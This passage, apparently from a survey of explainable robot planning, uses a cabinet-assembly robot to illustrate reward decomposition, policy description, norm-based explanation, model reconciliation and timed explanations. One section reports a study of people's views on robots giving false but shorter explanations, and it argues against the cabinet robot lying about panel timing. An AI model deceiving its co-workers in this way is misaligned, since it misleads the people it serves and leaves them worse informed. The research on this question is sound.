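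This is a general difficulty, because planners often return a plan that is good enough rather than the best one. When Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to harder problems, the new plan was sometimes better than the original. One new plan took about 85 time units less than the original, which took 256. When a person's suggestion leads to a better plan, the robot should adopt it, and the true answer to "Why didn't you do it that way?" is that the planner failed to find that plan. Even when the original plan is better, the comparison shows only that the robot chose well, and the planner may never have considered the alternative.

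### Splitting the value of an action into parts

Many learned policies depend on a number called the Q-value. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. The robot takes the action with the highest value, but the number alone doesn't reveal what makes that action good. If the designer builds the reward from named parts, the robot can learn a separate value for each part *c*:

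Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q*c*(*s*, *a*)

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) explains a choice between two actions by subtracting these values for one action from those for the other, part by part. In the cabinet example, every idle minute counts as −1, and the two parts of the value are waiting at the start and waiting during assembly.

| Part of the value | Screws first | Panels first | Difference |
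|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the start | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Waiting during assembly | 0 | −8 | +8 |
| Total | −8 | −12 | +4 |

The robot can now say, "Getting the screws first costs you 4 more minutes at the start but saves you 8 later."

The values can also reflect uncertainty. If the forecast is wrong a quarter of the time, the expected wait during assembly falls to 6 minutes when the panels come first. But "saves you 6 minutes later" would be a poor explanation, because on any one job the saving is either 8 minutes or nothing.

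With many parts, the full list of differences is too long to read out. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by reporting the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Suppose the cabinet robot also takes battery charge and clear aisles into account, and that fetching the screws first is better for the battery by the equivalent of 1 idle minute and worse for the aisles by the same amount. With the 4 extra minutes at the start, the disadvantages add up to 5, so the 8 minutes saved during assembly outweigh them without the battery advantage. The robot then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage on the list is necessary, which here means only the 4 extra minutes. If the list had two advantages, the disadvantages mentioned would have to outweigh the larger one alone, to show that the smaller one is needed too.

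The parts make sense only if they all describe the same future. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each part as if the robot will later act only for that part. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the method was originally designed to make learning more efficient. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that it can produce bad behaviour and misleading explanations. In a small grid world, their agent stood directly below a treasure that would have ended the game if taken, but it kept moving into a wall until time ran out. The value for treasure was learned as if the agent would take the treasure later, and the value for gold as if it would collect some gold first.

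Their own method first finds the next action with the best total value, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. They had no such proof for neural networks, but in their grid-world experiments the learned parts came very close to the true values.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later extended the idea to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out that named parts don't show when the agent expects each reward, and divides the total by time instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and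 Inam, 2025) also explains single actions by the outcomes expected over time. For the cabinet, such an explanation would show that the co-worker loses minutes 4 to 8 if the screws come first, and minutes 10 to 18 if the panels come first. This would help someone who has to fit another job into the gap.

None of these breakdowns includes the queue, because they describe consequences, not the facts that cause them. They also require preparation, because a robot that has learned from a single combined reward has no separate parts to report. An engineer could still estimate those parts by running the finished policy in simulation.

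An older robot navigator did something similar without predicting rewards. In *WHY* (2017), software modules called Advisors each score every possible movement from 0 to 10, and the robot compares the totals. To explain its choice, it finds the Advisors that rated that movement much higher or lower than the alternatives and translates their scores into phrases. The robot makes its decision using these same scores, but they measure preference rather than expected minutes, so the cabinet-builder couldn't use them to work out how long to wait.

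### Describing the policy or teaching it beforehand

A co-worker who sees the same robot every day may get more from learning its policy than from hearing about each action. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that describe a robot's policy and answer questions about it. They demonstrated the algorithms on hand-written controllers and on policies learned with tables and neural networks, so the method doesn't depend on a particular kind of decision-making software.

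One useful question is "When do you fetch screws?" A program can answer it by listing every situation in which the policy has the robot fetch screws, then searching for the shortest description that fits all of those situations and no others. For the cabinet robot, three yes-or-no facts matter: whether a queue is coming, whether the panels are on the bench and whether the screws are on the bench. These give eight possible situations, and the robot fetches screws in three of them. The shortest description is "I fetch screws when there are none on the bench and either a queue is coming or you already have the panels."

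Every additional fact doubles the number of situations, so 20 facts give about a million. The program can do this work before the shift starts. It can also include only the situations the robot has met, but then the description may be wrong about the others. Even an accurate description doesn't explain why the policy is good, since it leaves out the 4 minutes the robot saves.

The *AI Teacher* framework uses software to teach people a robot's policy by showing them examples before they work with the robot. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) measures a person's knowledge as the fraction of situations in which they correctly predict the robot's action. The software assigns a probability to each of several guesses the person might hold about the policy. After each example, it uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability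 of guesses that don't fit. A search algorithm then looks several examples ahead for the sequence that should teach the person most.

Suppose a new co-worker thinks the cabinet robot may always fetch panels first, always fetch screws first, or choose according to the queue. An example in which there is a queue and the robot fetches screws first rules out "always panels first". An example in which there is no queue and it fetches panels first rules out "always screws first". These two examples are enough to identify the rule, but a person who starts work during a busy week could see 20 jobs, all with a queue, and still not know whether the robot always fetches screws first.

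Qian and Unhelkar tested 24 people on three simulated robots, with 25 examples for each robot. An algorithm chose the examples, participants chose them, or participants could combine the two methods. On average, participants predicted 75% of the robots' actions correctly. For a recycling robot, 90% of answers were correct with the combined method, compared with 68% when the algorithm chose all the examples. But only eight people used each method with that robot, and across all three robots the method had no significant effect on predictions (*p* = 0.17) or on understanding of the robots' objectives (*p* = 0.22).

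More surprisingly, many participants quickly understood the recycling robot, which had about 80,000 possible situations, but several had most trouble with a navigation robot that had only 400. They found it difficult because it sometimes drove backwards and avoided even-numbered doors. Designers should therefore spend teaching time on behaviour that people would not expect, even if the task is simple. The participants took the test straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they would remember during a shift.

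### Causes, purposes and norms

A robot could use any of these methods and still leave out something that matters to the person. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that robots among people need to be able to explain the causes of an action, its purpose, and the norms that the robot followed or broke. Their example is a robot with a low battery that stays where it is because a child is blocking its charging station. Unless the robot mentions the child, it appears to have failed to recharge.

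For the cabinet robot, the cause is the queue and the purpose is to keep the co-worker from waiting. If the co-worker asks why the robot doesn't bring both loads at once, the explanation might include a norm, in this case a safety rule that forbids stacking screws on panels.

Arnold and colleagues also insist that an explanation describe the process that produced the action. If a robot apologises and says it was only trying to help, but nothing in its software represents helping, they consider the explanation manipulative. They want a robot to cite a rule only if that rule guides its behaviour.

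They show how this can work in ShopWorld, a simulated shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford either item but not both. It has two rules:

- For every item *x*, F(holding(*x*) ∧ leftStore): at some point, the robot must have left the shop with the item.
- For every item *x*, G¬(holding(*x*) ∧ ¬bought(*x*) ∧ leftStore): the robot must never be outside the shop with an item it hasn't bought.

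The ban on shoplifting ranks above the rule against leaving items behind. The planner counts how many items violate each rule, and a single theft outweighs any number of items left behind.

| What the robot could do | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

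The robot buys the glasses and leaves. If both rules had the same rank and weight, buying the watch and stealing the glasses would be just as good, because each plan would have one violation.

When someone asks why the robot's behaviour had a certain property, the software first checks that it did have that property. "Why didn't you buy anything?" has a false premise, so the robot replies that it bought the glasses. The software then checks whether the alternative was possible. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible, although this version of the software can't explain why.

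If the alternative was possible, the software finds the version of it that violates the rules least and compares it with what the robot did. Suppose the person asks why the robot didn't leave the shop with everything. The way to do this that violates the rules least is to pick up the glasses and the watch, buy only the watch and walk out. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but "that would have broken more important rules". If the person asks for details, the robot describes these actions and says that it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. It can then add that this is worse than leaving the watch behind.

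The person can also change the rules or ask about hypothetical ones. Without the rule that it must leave with every item, the robot would have walked out without buying anything, which shows that it bought the glasses only to satisfy that rule. A real shop would have to restrict who can change the rules, since the system treats "you may" as an instruction to delete one.

This resembles Krarup and colleagues' method, but here the planner looks for the course of action that violates the rules least, so the comparison closely matches how the robot decides. The comparison also helps reveal ties. The robot could just as well have bought the watch, so if someone asks why it chose the glasses, the accurate answer is that the choice was arbitrary.

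ShopWorld is much simpler than a workshop, because the robot knows everything about the shop and the result of every action is certain. Arnold and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a decision based on probabilities, which the cabinet robot would have to do if its queue forecast were unreliable.

### When prediction is enough, and when there is no rule to cite

Co-workers may not need reasons as long as they can predict what the robot will do. Arnold and colleagues concede that predictability may matter more than explanation in some coordinated tasks. A cabinet-builder who knows when the panels will arrive can plan around the robot without hearing about the queue.

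But prediction doesn't settle disagreements. The co-worker may know that the robot is about to fetch the screws and still order it to turn round. Predictions based on habit can also fail when circumstances change. Someone who has noticed that the robot always gets the screws first on Mondays will be wrong on the first Monday without a queue. Arnold and colleagues argue that knowing a robot's purpose helps people predict what it will do in other situations. Prediction is therefore enough for someone who only has to work around the robot, but someone who can overrule it also needs to know its reasons.

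Learned policies are harder to fit into this account. A robot might learn to keep aisles clear because it lost reward during training whenever it blocked one. Its neural network may contain no rule about aisles, only millions of numbers that make blocking them unlikely. The explanation "I don't block aisles" would then describe the robot's past behavior without naming anything that will constrain its next action.

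Arnold and colleagues suggest that some systems may be unsuitable for social settings unless accompanied by a person who can speak for them. This strict standard could exclude robots that do their jobs well. If a robot chooses the action with the highest sum of separate values, those values are a true part of its decision, even though nobody can say how the network arrived at them. Engineers can also simulate an alternative action and let the learned policy continue from there. This gives a fair comparison of consequences, though the robot may never have made that comparison itself.

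Another option is to learn the policy as rules from the start. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) uses just two rules to represent a policy for uncovering a block in a pile. If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above the target, the robot picks one up. If the gripper is holding a block, the robot puts it down away from the pile. The same rules work for a pile of any height, and it's possible to prove that a robot following them will eventually stop. A robot that acts on such rules can truthfully quote them as its reasons. However, the rules refer to facts such as the number of blocks above the target, which a robot that sees only camera images would first have to work out.

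### Getting an answer before it is too late

Several of these methods do most of their work in advance, which matters when a co-worker is waiting for an answer.

| Method | What the robot needs | Work left when someone asks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links | The conditions and effects of every action | Searching the finished plan |
| Contrastive replanning | A planner and names it shares with the person | Making a new plan |
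| Value in named parts | A reward with named parts and a learned value for each | Subtracting the values |
| Policy description | Facts that describe each situation, and a policy to query | Looking up a stored description |
| Ranked rules, as in ShopWorld | Explicit rules and a reliable model of the world | Finding the best alternative |

Replanning is the method most likely to keep people waiting. Krarup and colleagues measured it with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 planning problems. For each problem, the median question took less than 4 seconds longer than making the original plan, but the original plan took 245 seconds for the slowest problem. The medians exclude 86 questions for which the planner found no plan within its time limit, which was 6 minutes for the slowest problem and 3 minutes for the others. When the planner did find a new plan, it took up to 117 seconds longer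 than it had for the original.

The cabinet robot can't wait that long. If its co-worker has sent it for the panels, it has to turn back within 90 seconds to avoid the queue. The timings also cover only the search for a first plan. A robot that stops there to save time may compare its own carefully improved plan with a poor version of the person's idea.

The planner had the most trouble with questions about why the plan contained a certain action. To answer them, it had to find a plan without that action, and it failed on 30 of 120. This was also the most common kind of question in the study with people, making up 75 of 168. Krarup and colleagues suggest that the planner may have failed on some questions because the action was essential to the goal. A robot could save time by checking the plan's causal links first. If nothing else can supply a condition that a later step requires, the robot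 can say so immediately instead of searching for a plan that can't exist.

Arnold and colleagues' method may also be slow on larger tasks, because the planner has to track the state of every rule as well as the state of the world. With 1,000 situations and five rules that can each be in two states, the planner has to consider up to 32,000 combinations. They acknowledge that the method must be more efficient for real use. It does save time on follow-up questions, because the robot stores the comparison and can add details to a short first answer without planning again.

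If the cabinet robot stores the alternatives it weighed, as Langley and colleagues require, it can answer "Why not the panels first?" immediately. For less predictable questions, a designer could give the robot a few seconds to replan and, if that isn't enough, have it answer using a causal link or its stored values.

In that case the robot should say "I haven't found a way to do that" rather than "That's impossible". Sarwar (2025) explains in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid plan exists for a system that combines separate actions with continuous change, such as a robot whose battery drains as it drives. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that there is no plan, so Sarwar's software runs a separate check that tries to prove this within set bounds. The robot should tell a co-worker that their idea can't work within those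 bounds only if such a check proves it.

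## Fitting the explanation to what the person believes, and spreading it over the task

The methods for finding a robot's reasons draw mainly on the robot's own knowledge. But a true reason doesn't help someone who already knows it or is confused about something else. Model reconciliation chooses what to say by comparing the robot's model of the task with the person's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) as an alternative to what they call a soliloquy, in which the software justifies a plan only in terms of its own model.

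### A search for the smallest set of corrections

Each model contains facts about the present situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. Let R be the robot's model and H the person's. For any model M, cost(π, M) is what plan π would cost if M were true, and best(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that would work. A plan that wouldn't work has infinite cost. The robot's plan π needs explaining when

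cost(π, R) = best(R), but cost(π, H) > best(H).

In other words, the robot knows of no better plan, but the person does, or thinks so. An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which brings one fact in H into line with R. It has to narrow the gap between the cost of the robot's plan and the cost of the best plan in the person's model. It is complete if it closes the gap:

cost(π, H + E) = best(H + E).

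The minimal complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that does this.

Suppose the cabinet-builder is now wrong about three things. They don't know about the queue. They think the robot's battery is full, but it is so low that the robot must stop to charge at minute 8, after its second trip, before it can take another job. They think the panels are on their usual shelf, but someone has moved the panels to a spot just as far from the bench.

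The robot plans to fetch the screws, fetch the panels and then charge. Charging keeps it from other work, which we can count as 2 idle minutes, so the plan's total is 8 + 2 = 10. The co-worker thinks the best plan is to fetch the panels and then the screws without charging, for a total of 4.

| Corrections | Best plan in the corrected model | Cost of that plan | Cost of the robot's plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
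| None | Panels, screws | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Shelf | Panels, screws | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Battery | Panels, screws, charge | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Queue | Screws, panels | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Queue and battery | Screws, panels, charge | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The minimal complete explanation is therefore "A queue is about to form at the screw store, and my battery is low." Adding the shelf to any row changes nothing, because the trip takes 4 minutes either way.

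This depends on how much detail the plan contains. If it included the step "drive to the new shelf", the co-worker would expect the robot to find no panels there. The plan would fail in their model, so the explanation would have to mention the shelf. A designer who wants short explanations should describe the plan in no more detail than the co-worker cares about.

To find the smallest set, the software works outwards from the person's model:

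1. Start with the person's model and no corrections.
2. Find the cheapest plan in the current model.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, stop and report the corrections made so far.
4. Otherwise, create new models by adding each remaining correction in turn, and go back to step 2 with the untested model that has the fewest corrections.

When models have the same number of corrections, the software first tries those whose latest correction concerns an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

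With three possible corrections, there are at most eight models to test. Each further correction doubles that maximum, and each test means solving a planning problem. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' block-stacking problems, the search took 18 seconds with 3 differences between the models and almost two hours with 10. The explanations for the block-stacking and rover problems with 10 differences needed only one to three corrections, but those for some delivery problems had to correct all five differences.

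A faster version replaces the search for an optimal plan with simpler checks, such as whether every action enables a later one. On two delivery problems it returned three corrections, while the smallest complete explanation had five. So the shorter explanations must have left the robot's plan looking worse than some alternative.

Even a complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, the robot Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The operator knows none of this and wonders why Fetch tucks its arm. The minimal complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If the operator later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because the operator still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the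 torso.

A monotonic explanation remains complete whatever other true corrections the person receives. For Fetch, the smallest one has two parts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. In the cabinet example, the queue and the battery already form a monotonic explanation, because learning about the shelf would not change the comparison. Monotonic explanations seem better suited to people who work with the same robot every day, but they can take much longer to compute. In the rover problems, finding one took from 34 minutes to more than an hour, while finding a minimal complete explanation took less than two minutes.

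### Testing the method on people

A year later, the same group tested the method on people in a second paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). The paper used the example of a robot searching a damaged building. Its commander is outside with an old map that doesn't show which corridors are now open or blocked by rubble.

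In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and each justified 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 people who weren't told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal and complete. People can therefore produce such explanations, but they don't seem to do so by default. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some of which compared the costs of different routes.

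In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation usually answered correctly, and most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

After a complete explanation, however, the correct answer was always "the best available", so someone who trusted the robot blindly would have scored just as well. Better evidence comes from a few maps on which some participants received an incomplete explanation, which proved only that the route would work. They usually recognised this, so they must have been checking the routes. But Chakraborti and colleagues had no group that judged the same routes without explanations, so their experiment doesn't measure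 how much the corrections improved people's judgements.

### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

In the 2017 method, the robot has an exact copy of the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own. A cabinet robot would rarely have such a copy. It might know that its co-worker has seen the job sheet but not whether they have heard about the queue.

One solution is to list the facts that the robot is unsure whether the person believes. Two uncertain facts give four possible models of the person, and ten give 1,024. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how to find a single set of corrections that works for all of them without testing each one. The software builds only the easiest model, where every uncertain fact is set to allow the most plans, and the hardest, where every one is set to allow the fewest.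 If the robot's plan works in the hardest model and is optimal in the easiest, it must be optimal in all the models in between.

Suppose the cabinet robot doesn't know whether its co-worker has heard about the queue or the low battery. Its plan works even in the hardest model, with a queue and a low battery. In the easiest model, with neither, the best plan costs 4 and the robot's costs 10. Mentioning the queue raises the best plan's cost to 8, and mentioning the battery as well raises it to 10, so the robot has to mention both.

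However, the co-worker may already know one or both facts. The robot could ask first, but that takes time too. If explaining the queue takes 5 seconds and asking about it takes 4, including the answer, asking saves time on average only when the co-worker is more than 80% likely to know already. Asking makes more sense when one answer could spare the person a long explanation.

Another approach is to learn which messages help. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) propose showing people single steps of a robot's behaviour, along with different messages about the task, and asking whether each step makes sense. A program learns from the answers to predict which steps people will understand after a given set of messages. The robot can then look for the set that takes the least effort to convey and makes every step understandable. This works only if the new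 listener has much the same beliefs as the people who supplied the answers. It also assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter.

Their example shows why explaining the action that looks odd isn't enough. A new employee at a warehouse sees a robot leave its delivery route to visit a docking station. Telling the employee that the robot recharges at the station won't help if they think its battery is full. The cabinet-builder has the same mistaken belief, so "I'm going to charge" would explain less than "My battery is low."

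A robot can also update its estimate of the person's beliefs as the work goes on. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a system that represents the joint plan as a graph. The graph holds both the robot's knowledge and its best guess at the person's, so the robot can compare the two at any point in the task.

The person's question may be evidence enough. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that stores no model of its user. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object. It then checks, in this order, whether the robot:

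1. knows this kind of object
2. can in fact perform the action now
3. has located the object in the scene
4. lacks a condition that the action requires

The answer comes from the first check that explains the problem. If the user asks about a "greenish cup" that the robot hasn't located, the robot says it hasn't located the cup. Language models make it easier to match the user's words to the robot's names for objects, because the user doesn't have to know that the cup is named "green_mug".

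Besch and colleagues tested parts of the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, three times each. The system was right every time about whether the robot had located an object, but only 79% of the time about which condition was missing. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was named after an IKEA product, and the language model sometimes mistook it for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92%. One researcher and the language model that wrote the answers both scored them, and their scores agreed closely. The researchers have not yet run a study with users.

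The system answers questions about why an action is impossible, so it could explain why the cabinet robot can't pick up a hinge, but not why it fetches the screws first. The researchers plan to extend it to questions about whether a plan is the best one. The system also explains only when asked, and people often don't ask.

### When the person can't work out the best plan

The 2017 definition also assumes that a person with the right facts can plan as well as the robot. The experiment with commanders gives reason to doubt this. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but participants may also have been unable to rule out a better route.

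A co-worker who is sorting tools may not manage the arithmetic, which is another reason for the cabinet robot to give the idle minutes for both orders when it reports the queue.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the robot assume people consider several good plans, not only the best one. Sarwar goes further and questions whether an explanation has to prove a plan optimal.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a simpler test, in which the robot's plan has to be at least as good as the alternatives the person has in mind. If the co-worker asks only "Why not the panels first?", the robot just needs to correct their belief about the queue. With that correction, doing the panels first costs 12 without charging and 14 with it, compared with 10 for the robot's plan. The robot can leave out the battery until someone asks about it.

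The software should treat the co-worker's question as covering every plan in which the panels come first, not just the exact plan the co-worker has in mind, which is panels, then screws, without charging. Mentioning the low battery would be enough to rule out that exact plan, because the robot has to charge. But the co-worker could reply, "Then get the panels first and charge afterwards," and the robot would still have to explain the queue.

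The book also recommends simplifying the problem for the person, for example by explaining one part of the task at a time or showing a specific plan that turns out worse. It is difficult to predict how much thinking each explanation will require, and Sreedharan and colleagues say that researchers are still far from being able to model this accurately.

### When an untrue explanation would be shorter

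The search considers only corrections that agree with the robot's model. Without this restriction, it could sometimes find a shorter explanation that is false according to that model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about such a case, in which rubble in several places forces a rescuer to take a roundabout route. To justify the route truthfully, the rescuer would have to list every blockage, but falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would be enough.

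Participants judged a hypothetical rescue in which a human deceived a human teammate, a robot deceived a human, or a human deceived a robot. They tended to accept the lie, most of all when the teammate was a robot. When they heard that the teammate would probably find out, they no longer approved unless the teammate was a robot. None of them had to keep working with a robot that had lied to them.

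The cabinet robot could falsely say that the panels won't be ready until minute 4. This would justify fetching the screws first just as well as the queue does. But the co-worker might then turn down a colleague who offers to bring the panels over at minute 2, and wait 6 minutes longer than necessary. They also wouldn't learn about the queue, which they will need to know about on the next job.

Summarising is a more acceptable way to save words. Participants also considered the statement that two parts of the building have no connection on the upper side of the map. This was true, but the rescuer hadn't used it to plan the route. Only 15% objected when both teammates were human, and support was stronger when a robot gave the explanation. The cabinet robot could say, "Screws will take much longer to get later on." This leaves out how the robot reached its decision, but it won't mislead anyone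 about the job.

The restriction also guarantees only that the corrections match the robot's own model, which may be wrong. RADAR, a planning assistant that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, allows for this by letting people reject individual corrections. In their firefighting example, the assistant's plan includes alerting the fire chief before sending out rescuers or large fire engines. The commander agrees about the rescuers but says the engines don't require an alert. The assistant updates its model and makes a new plan. Similarly, a cabinet-builder who knew that the correction about the queue was wrong could reject it, and the robot would fetch the panels first.

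### Giving each correction when the plan calls for it

A minimal complete explanation can still be too much to take in at once. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) divide the explanation into parts and deliver each one when the robot is about to do something the person wouldn't expect.

The software works out the plan the person expects and finds the robot's first action that differs from it. Just before that action, the robot gives the smallest set of corrections that makes the person expect it. The software then works out the plan the person now expects and repeats the process for the next difference.

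At minute 0, the cabinet-builder expects the robot to fetch the panels and then the screws. The robot is about to fetch the screws, so it mentions the queue. The cabinet-builder now expects screws and then panels, which matches the robot's next two actions. At minute 8, the cabinet-builder expects the robot to be ready for another job. The robot is about to charge instead, so it mentions the battery. It never mentions the shelf.

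Zakershahrak and colleagues developed three variants, which differ in what has to match:

- **The plan so far.** The person's expected plan must match every action up to the present, including those the robot has already finished. This prevents a new correction from making an earlier action look wrong, as could happen to Fetch's operator.
- **The next action.** Only the actions since the last sub-explanation have to match. This suits people who are too busy to think back over what the robot has done, but a later correction may lead them to question an earlier action.
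- **Any optimal plan.** The robot's actions so far need to match only one of the plans that would be optimal in the person's model. If the queue added 6 minutes instead of 10, for example, either order of trips would cause 8 idle minutes. Software that compares the robot's plan with a single expected plan might explain the order unnecessarily, whereas this variant would not.

For the third variant, the software finds the best plan in the person's model, then the best one that begins with the robot's actions. If the two are equally good, the robot's actions fit an optimal plan and the robot doesn't have to explain them. The software can check this without listing every optimal plan.

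The first variant is the hardest to compute. To guarantee that later corrections won't undermine earlier ones, the software has to search backwards from the robot's model for the largest set of corrections it can safely postpone. Zakershahrak and colleagues found this too slow and used a forward search instead. When a later correction causes a conflict, the forward search has to revise the earlier sub-explanations. The robot can't take back what it has already said, so the search must finish before the robot starts work. If the queue then fails to form, the prepared explanations no longer fit the situation.

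On 10 test problems, the three variants took from about 2 to 107 seconds on a laptop, compared with 29 to 314 seconds for a full explanation. This is fast enough for preparation before a shift, but the slower cases would miss the cabinet robot's 90-second limit for turning back. For simplicity, the researchers left out mistaken beliefs about the goal or the initial situation. The queue and the low battery are part of the initial situation, so the cabinet robot would need the fuller definition from 2017.

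### The rover experiment

Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated rover that collected samples and took photographs on Mars. Their introduction to the task left out several facts, including that the rover had limited storage and had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants watched 30 actions, including two random ones that the researchers had added, and marked any that seemed questionable. The researchers also gave them three spatial puzzles to keep them busy.

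Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation. The researchers excluded everyone who missed the two added actions, which left 94 people.

| Explanation | People kept | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation at once | 19 | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| Full explanation, split at random | 19 | 0.75 | 8.8 |
| Matching the plan so far | 20 | 0.86 | 5.3 |
| Matching the next action | 18 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
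| Matching any optimal plan | 18 | 0.87 | 4.9 |

Participants who received sub-explanations at the chosen moments were significantly more accurate and questioned fewer actions than those in the other two groups (p < 0.001 for both). They also reported lower overall workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (p = 0.0068). The three variants did not differ significantly from one another.

The group that heard the explanation split up at random did worse than the group that heard it all at once (p = 0.043 for accuracy), so breaking up an explanation doesn't help by itself. A fact given at a random moment may come after the action it was supposed to explain.

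The full explanation may have been longer than necessary. It contained five corrections, while the third variant needed only three in total. Because that variant stops only when the robot's plan is optimal in the person's model, its three corrections should also have formed a complete explanation. A fairer test would have given those three corrections all at once. But length can't explain the whole result, because the first variant used six corrections and still did better than the full explanation.

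Excluding people for wrong answers is a more serious problem. It removed more than a third of the participants, and the explanations could have affected who stayed. If one kind of explanation had led people to accept everything, those who missed the added actions would have been excluded from the results instead of lowering their group's score. Each group lost between 10 and 12 of its 30 members, so there is no sign that this happened, but a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

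The exclusions also mean that accuracy and the number of questioned actions are largely the same measure. Everyone who remained had caught both added actions, so they could lose accuracy only by questioning actions that were fine. Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the drop in questioned actions as a sign of trust. But people may equally have questioned fewer actions because they understood the rover better, or because regular messages made its actions seem more reasonable. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would need to include more faulty actions and count the ones people missed.

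Participants supervised the rover and did puzzles, but they didn't depend on it for parts or coordinate their movements with it. This matters for timing because the method delivers a correction when the robot's next action calls for it, regardless of what the person is doing. The cabinet-builder starts work at minute 8, so the robot would do better to mention the battery while they are still waiting. That would also warn them that the robot won't be available after the second trip. With only two corrections to remember, the co-worker gains little from hearing them separately. Spreading corrections out makes more sense on a longer job, where someone who hears six facts at the start may have forgotten the last one by the time it matters.

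## Choosing between speech, displays and movement

A robot can communicate through speech, a display, or movement that makes its goal clear. Speech reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it interrupts them and competes with other noise. People can read a display when they have time, but they have to look away from their work to do so. Movement can show where the robot is going without words, but showing why is much harder, and clearer movements often take longer.

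The cabinet robot can easily say "A queue is about to form at the screw store", but conveying this through movement is almost impossible. The arrival time of the panels suits a display, because the co-worker may want to check it more than once. The robot's route will show which load it is fetching anyway, so the designer only has to decide how early the route should make this clear.

### Speech and lights in a medical team

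*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) compared speech and lights in teams that were short of time. The robot was a hospital cart with six drawers of supplies, a loudspeaker and a strip of lights around the drawers. Eighty-four people, 39 of them with some clinical background, worked in teams of three or four to resuscitate a manikin. Each team did three five-minute rounds while a researcher controlled the cart.

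In one round, when the team needed supplies, the cart said which drawer held them ("Drawer 1"), and it flashed all its lights when a dose of medication was due. In another, it flashed the lights on the correct drawer and spoke the medication reminders. In the remaining round, it gave no help. People reported the lowest workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire with spoken drawer numbers and flashing reminders, a higher workload with the opposite arrangement, and the highest with no help.

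The choice of channel affected people's opinions of the cart more than their workload. Partial η², which measures how much of the variation is associated with the condition, was 0.08 to 0.16 for the workload scales and 0.26 to 0.45 for ratings of usefulness and ease of use. The researchers swapped both channels at once, so the experiment can't show whether the spoken drawer numbers or the flashing reminders made the difference. The analysis also treats teammates as independent, although they took part in the same rounds, so the very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Tanjim and colleagues did not report whether the teams worked faster.

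In their pilot study of 19 people, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and participants rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish. The researchers cut the message to two words and numbered the drawers. They also dropped alert sounds for these messages, because participants couldn't tell from them what the cart was recommending. The cabinet robot should likewise start with the words that matter most, such as "Queue at the screws".

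Tanjim and colleagues warn that a team may miss the lights if nobody is near the cart. Speech works wherever people are standing, but in a loud room it adds to the noise, and hospital staff already hear so many alarms that they stop responding to some.

### Arrows and heatmaps in a headset

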